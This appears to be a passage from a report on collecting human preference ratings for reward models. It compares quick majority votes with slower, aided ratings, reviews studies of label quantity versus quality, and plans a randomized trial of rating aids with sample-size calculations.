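If 10% of the pairs are misleading, five quick ratings give the right result for 72.0% of all pairs, compared with 68.5% for one slow rating. If 40% are misleading, five quick ratings are right for 58.6% and one slow rating for 64.0%. The two methods are equally accurate when about 22% are misleading.

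The slow rater in this example is better on both kinds of pair. If the aid only reduces random slips on ordinary pairs and leaves accuracy on misleading pairs at 40%, the break-even share of misleading pairs rises to 44%. Above that share, the slow rating is more accurate overall than the vote only because voting lowers accuracy on misleading pairs. A single quick rating would also be right on 40% of them, at a fifth of the cost.

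The table shows how the break-even point changes with the price of a slow rating. Quick ratings are better when the share of misleading pairs is below the figure in the last two columns.

| Quick ratings for the price of one slow one | Majority right, ordinary pairs | Majority right, misleading pairs | Break-even if the slow rater is right on 55% of misleading pairs | Break-even if the slow rater is right on 40% |
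|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 35% | 8% | 28% |
| 5 | 76% | 32% | 22% | 44% |
| 7 | 80% | 29% | 28% | 48% |

How much more a slower rating costs varies widely in practice. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute per item to give a judgment, then about five minutes to explain it aloud, so a judgment with reasons took roughly six times as long as a judgment alone. Practised workers in McDonnell and colleagues' experiment needed only two more seconds to copy out a quotation. When an aid adds almost nothing to the price, a developer doesn't have to choose between more ratings and better ones. Having a second worker review the first one's rating can also be cheaper than collecting five votes.

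A larger budget favours slow ratings if slow raters are right more than half the time on misleading pairs. With five times the money, the majority of 25 quick ratings is right on 94% of ordinary pairs and 15% of misleading ones. The majority of five slow ratings is right on 84% and 59%, and the share of misleading pairs at which the two methods are equally accurate falls from 22% to 19%. With unlimited money, the majority of slow ratings would be right on every pair, while the majority of quick ratings would be wrong on every misleading pair.

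The example also assumes that all ordinary pairs are equally difficult. If quick raters are right 90% of the time on half of these pairs and 40% on the other half, their average is still 65%. The majority of five is also right 65% of the time, so paying for four more ratings per pair doesn't improve accuracy. A developer therefore needs to know how accuracy varies between pairs before relying on majority votes.

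To estimate the share of misleading pairs, she could have experts check a random sample of 200 and count those in which the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted. If they found 22%, the 95% interval would run from about 16% to 28%. She could then rule out 44%, but if the break-even point is also near 22%, she couldn't tell which side of it the true share falls on.

Buying slow ratings only where quick raters disagree may cost less, but it would target misleading pairs poorly. In the example, five quick raters split three to two on 52% of ordinary pairs and 58% of misleading ones, so a close vote does little to distinguish them. It would be better to buy slow ratings for pairs where the quick majority chose the longer answer.

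### More votes or more pairs

Instead of buying five quick ratings of the same pair, a developer could buy one for each of five pairs and let the reward model average out the errors. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used three datasets, a second label on an item improved predictions of a panel's votes only about a third as much as the first. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget over more items did better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. But the aim was to predict the panel's opinions, including any bias its members shared.

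When labels are noisier, rating old items again can help more than rating new ones. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled amounts of error to the labels of handwritten digits. The more errors they added, the more it helped to relabel old images instead of labeling new ones. This result applies to random errors, not to biases that raters share, such as a preference for bold type.

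The same distinction limits a proposal to make raters work much faster. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) sped workers up until mistakes became normal, then corrected them by varying the order of the items and modelling how long people take to respond. This was often ten times faster than ordinary majority voting on tasks such as checking images and sorting text by topic. Varying the order helps when workers react too late and mark the wrong item, because the mistakes fall on different items for different people, but it would not help if everyone preferred the longer answer.

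*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compared cheap and expensive labels at the same total cost. A small language model supplied cheap labels at a hypothetical 10 cents each, and correct labels cost $1 each. The researchers used them to train a larger model on question-answering tasks. Buying only cheap labels worked best with budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best with $256 or $512, and buying only correct labels worked best from $1,024. The pattern resembles the effect of a larger budget in the voting example, but it probably overstates the case for slow human ratings, which are not always correct.

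*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Human work on each pair took between 10 seconds and five minutes, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. The paper compared curated with uncurated data, so it does not show whether people who spent five minutes on a pair gave better ratings than those who spent ten seconds.

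### Digits, clothes and difficult handwriting

*An Empirical Study on the Effect of Quick and Careful Labeling Styles* (Chang, Yang and Igarashi, 2022) compared quick and careful work directly, though with images instead of text. A company in Japan had 24 of its employees each label 100 images of handwritten digits, 100 of clothes, and 100 of handwritten Japanese letters that even Japanese readers find hard to recognise. Each set had ten possible labels.

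Half of the participants had to work as quickly as possible and guess when unsure. A timer prompted them to choose after five seconds but did not force them to. The other half had to work as carefully as possible, with no time limit, and knew they would earn 1.5 times as much. Both groups labelled the same images.

| Images | Time per 100, quick | Time per 100, careful | Correct, quick | Correct, careful |
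|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 min 23 s | 4 min 42 s | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Clothes | 5 min 6 s | 6 min 58 s | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Difficult letters | 5 min 37 s | 10 min 13 s | 58.1% | 60.1% |

The researchers conclude that care helps only when images are moderately difficult. This fits both AISI's suggestion about very easy and very hard choices and the difference between the train pair and the aspirin pair.

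The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. With 12 people in each group, the 95% interval for the gain on clothes runs from about zero to nine points. For the letters it runs from a loss of four points to a gain of eight, so care may have helped just as much there. The experiment also changed the instructions, the time limit and the pay together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

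The careful group's advantage on clothes came late. On the first 50 images, it was right 73.7% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the quick group, despite taking almost a minute and a half longer. On the last 50, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the quick group, and took only 23 seconds longer. Perhaps careful work at the start taught people to tell similar clothes apart, which would make slow ratings more worthwhile early in a project. The groups were small, so this explanation needs another test.

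Chang and colleagues then used the labels to train three simple image classifiers. For clothes, where the careful labels were clearly better, they raised accuracy on new images by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the method. For digits and letters, the difference was never more than 0.2 points.

This still does not answer AISI's question, because each classifier was trained on 1,200 labels, whether they came from the careful group or the quick one. The careful group cost $960 and the quick group $640, so $960 would have bought about 1,800 quick labels of each kind. The researchers did not test whether these would have trained a better classifier than 1,200 careful ones. The images also had nothing like bold type to draw people towards a particular wrong label.

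### A trial on a developer's own raters

A developer could settle the question for her own raters by randomly assigning each one to work with no aid, a bonus, a delay or a required justification. Everyone would judge the same pairs for the same basic hourly pay. She should assign raters after they agree to take part, so that they can't choose the group that suits them.

The most important pairs would differ only in length or only in confidence. For length, she could have a language model write padded and plain versions of the same answer, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. For confidence, one version might say a train "probably" arrives at 12:15 and the other that it "definitely" does. Someone should check each pair, because changing the tone can change the content. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructions to be less assertive raised the share of answers with a refusal error from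 3.5% to 24%.

She could also reverse the length difference in real answers, as Yang and colleagues did. If the better answer had 1,000 words and the worse one 600, they asked for a new version of the worse answer with about 1,400 words, which kept the gap at 400. Rating these pairs is closer to ordinary rating work, but the extra words may add useful content, so these pairs can't replace the padded ones.

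The other measures of quality need their own pairs. Known-answer pairs, with the error placed in the longer answer half the time, would show whether accuracy improves. A few repeated pairs would measure random error. Raters who contradict themselves should stay in the main comparison, because removing such raters changed the average harm rating in Ghafouri and colleagues' data.

Everyone should also start by rating some pairs without an aid. If many people in the justification group then leave, the developer can check whether those who stayed were already better raters. She should report how many people started and finished in each group.

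To compare slow ratings with extra quick ones, she needs the full cost of each rating, including bonuses and the time spent reviewing justifications. If a justified rating costs as much as three ordinary ones, she can compare its accuracy on the known-answer pairs with that of the majority vote of three raters from the group without an aid. She can also spend the same amount on each kind of rating, train a reward model on each set, and test both models on the same new pairs.

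### How many ratings it would take

Suppose raters without an aid choose the padded answer 60% of the time, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 55%. With an 80% chance of detecting it and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent ratings needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

Ratings from the same person are not independent, because someone who likes long answers will tend to choose them repeatedly. If each rater judges 20 padded pairs and the correlation between ratings from the same person is 0.05, the developer has to multiply the total by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. That brings it to about 2,980 ratings per group, from roughly 150 people. The developer should check the assumed 0.05 in a pilot, because a correlation of 0.2 would require about 7,340 ratings per group.

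Four groups would supply almost 12,000 ratings of padded pairs, at a cost of about $3,600 at 30 cents each, not counting the aids or the other pairs. Testing confidence as well would require roughly as many more ratings. If she also corrected strictly for comparing three aids with the same control group, she would need about 3,980 ratings per group instead of 2,980.

She should use at least a hundred different padded pairs, because with fewer, the result might depend on a few odd ones. Raters who saw 20 padded pairs in a row would probably guess the purpose, so it would be better to scatter them through several days of ordinary work.

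Smaller trials can detect only large effects. Yang and colleagues had only 12 lawyers when they reversed the lengths of the legal answers. The 95% interval for the fall in the excellent answers' share ran from 11 to 41 points, so a trial of that size would probably miss a five-point change.

The developer must also decide in advance what counts as an improvement. If the share choosing the padded answer falls from 60% to 50%, length has stopped mattering. If it falls to 30%, raters may be sensibly rejecting repetition, or they may have become suspicious of long answers in general. The known-answer pairs in which the longer answer is right would help distinguish these two explanations.

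### Results that would mislead

Longer rating times would not show that an aid had worked. A forced delay lengthens them automatically, and people also slow down when they can't decide. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, raters who disagreed moved between the question and the answers slightly more often than those who agreed (an average of 2.56 moves, against 2.42). Chang's careful group spent longer on the second half of the difficult letters than on the first, but its accuracy fell from 62.8% to 57.3%, a drop that could be due to chance.

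Raters who agree more may be less accurate. In the invented example, two quick raters agree on 52% of misleading pairs and two slow raters agree on 50.5%, but the slow raters are right more often. When raters share a mistake, an aid that corrects it for some of them can lower agreement until most have changed their minds. In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers who used scoring sheets agreed moderately well on the scores (reliability was 0.44, where 1 is perfect) but gave the better answer the higher score only 54% of the time.

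The length of a justification would be just as poor a measure. A rater who has added the times can write "9:40 plus 2:35 is 12:15", while one who hasn't can write a paragraph about how clear and thorough the other answer is. If the developer rejects short explanations, raters will write longer ones whether or not they have checked the arrival time.
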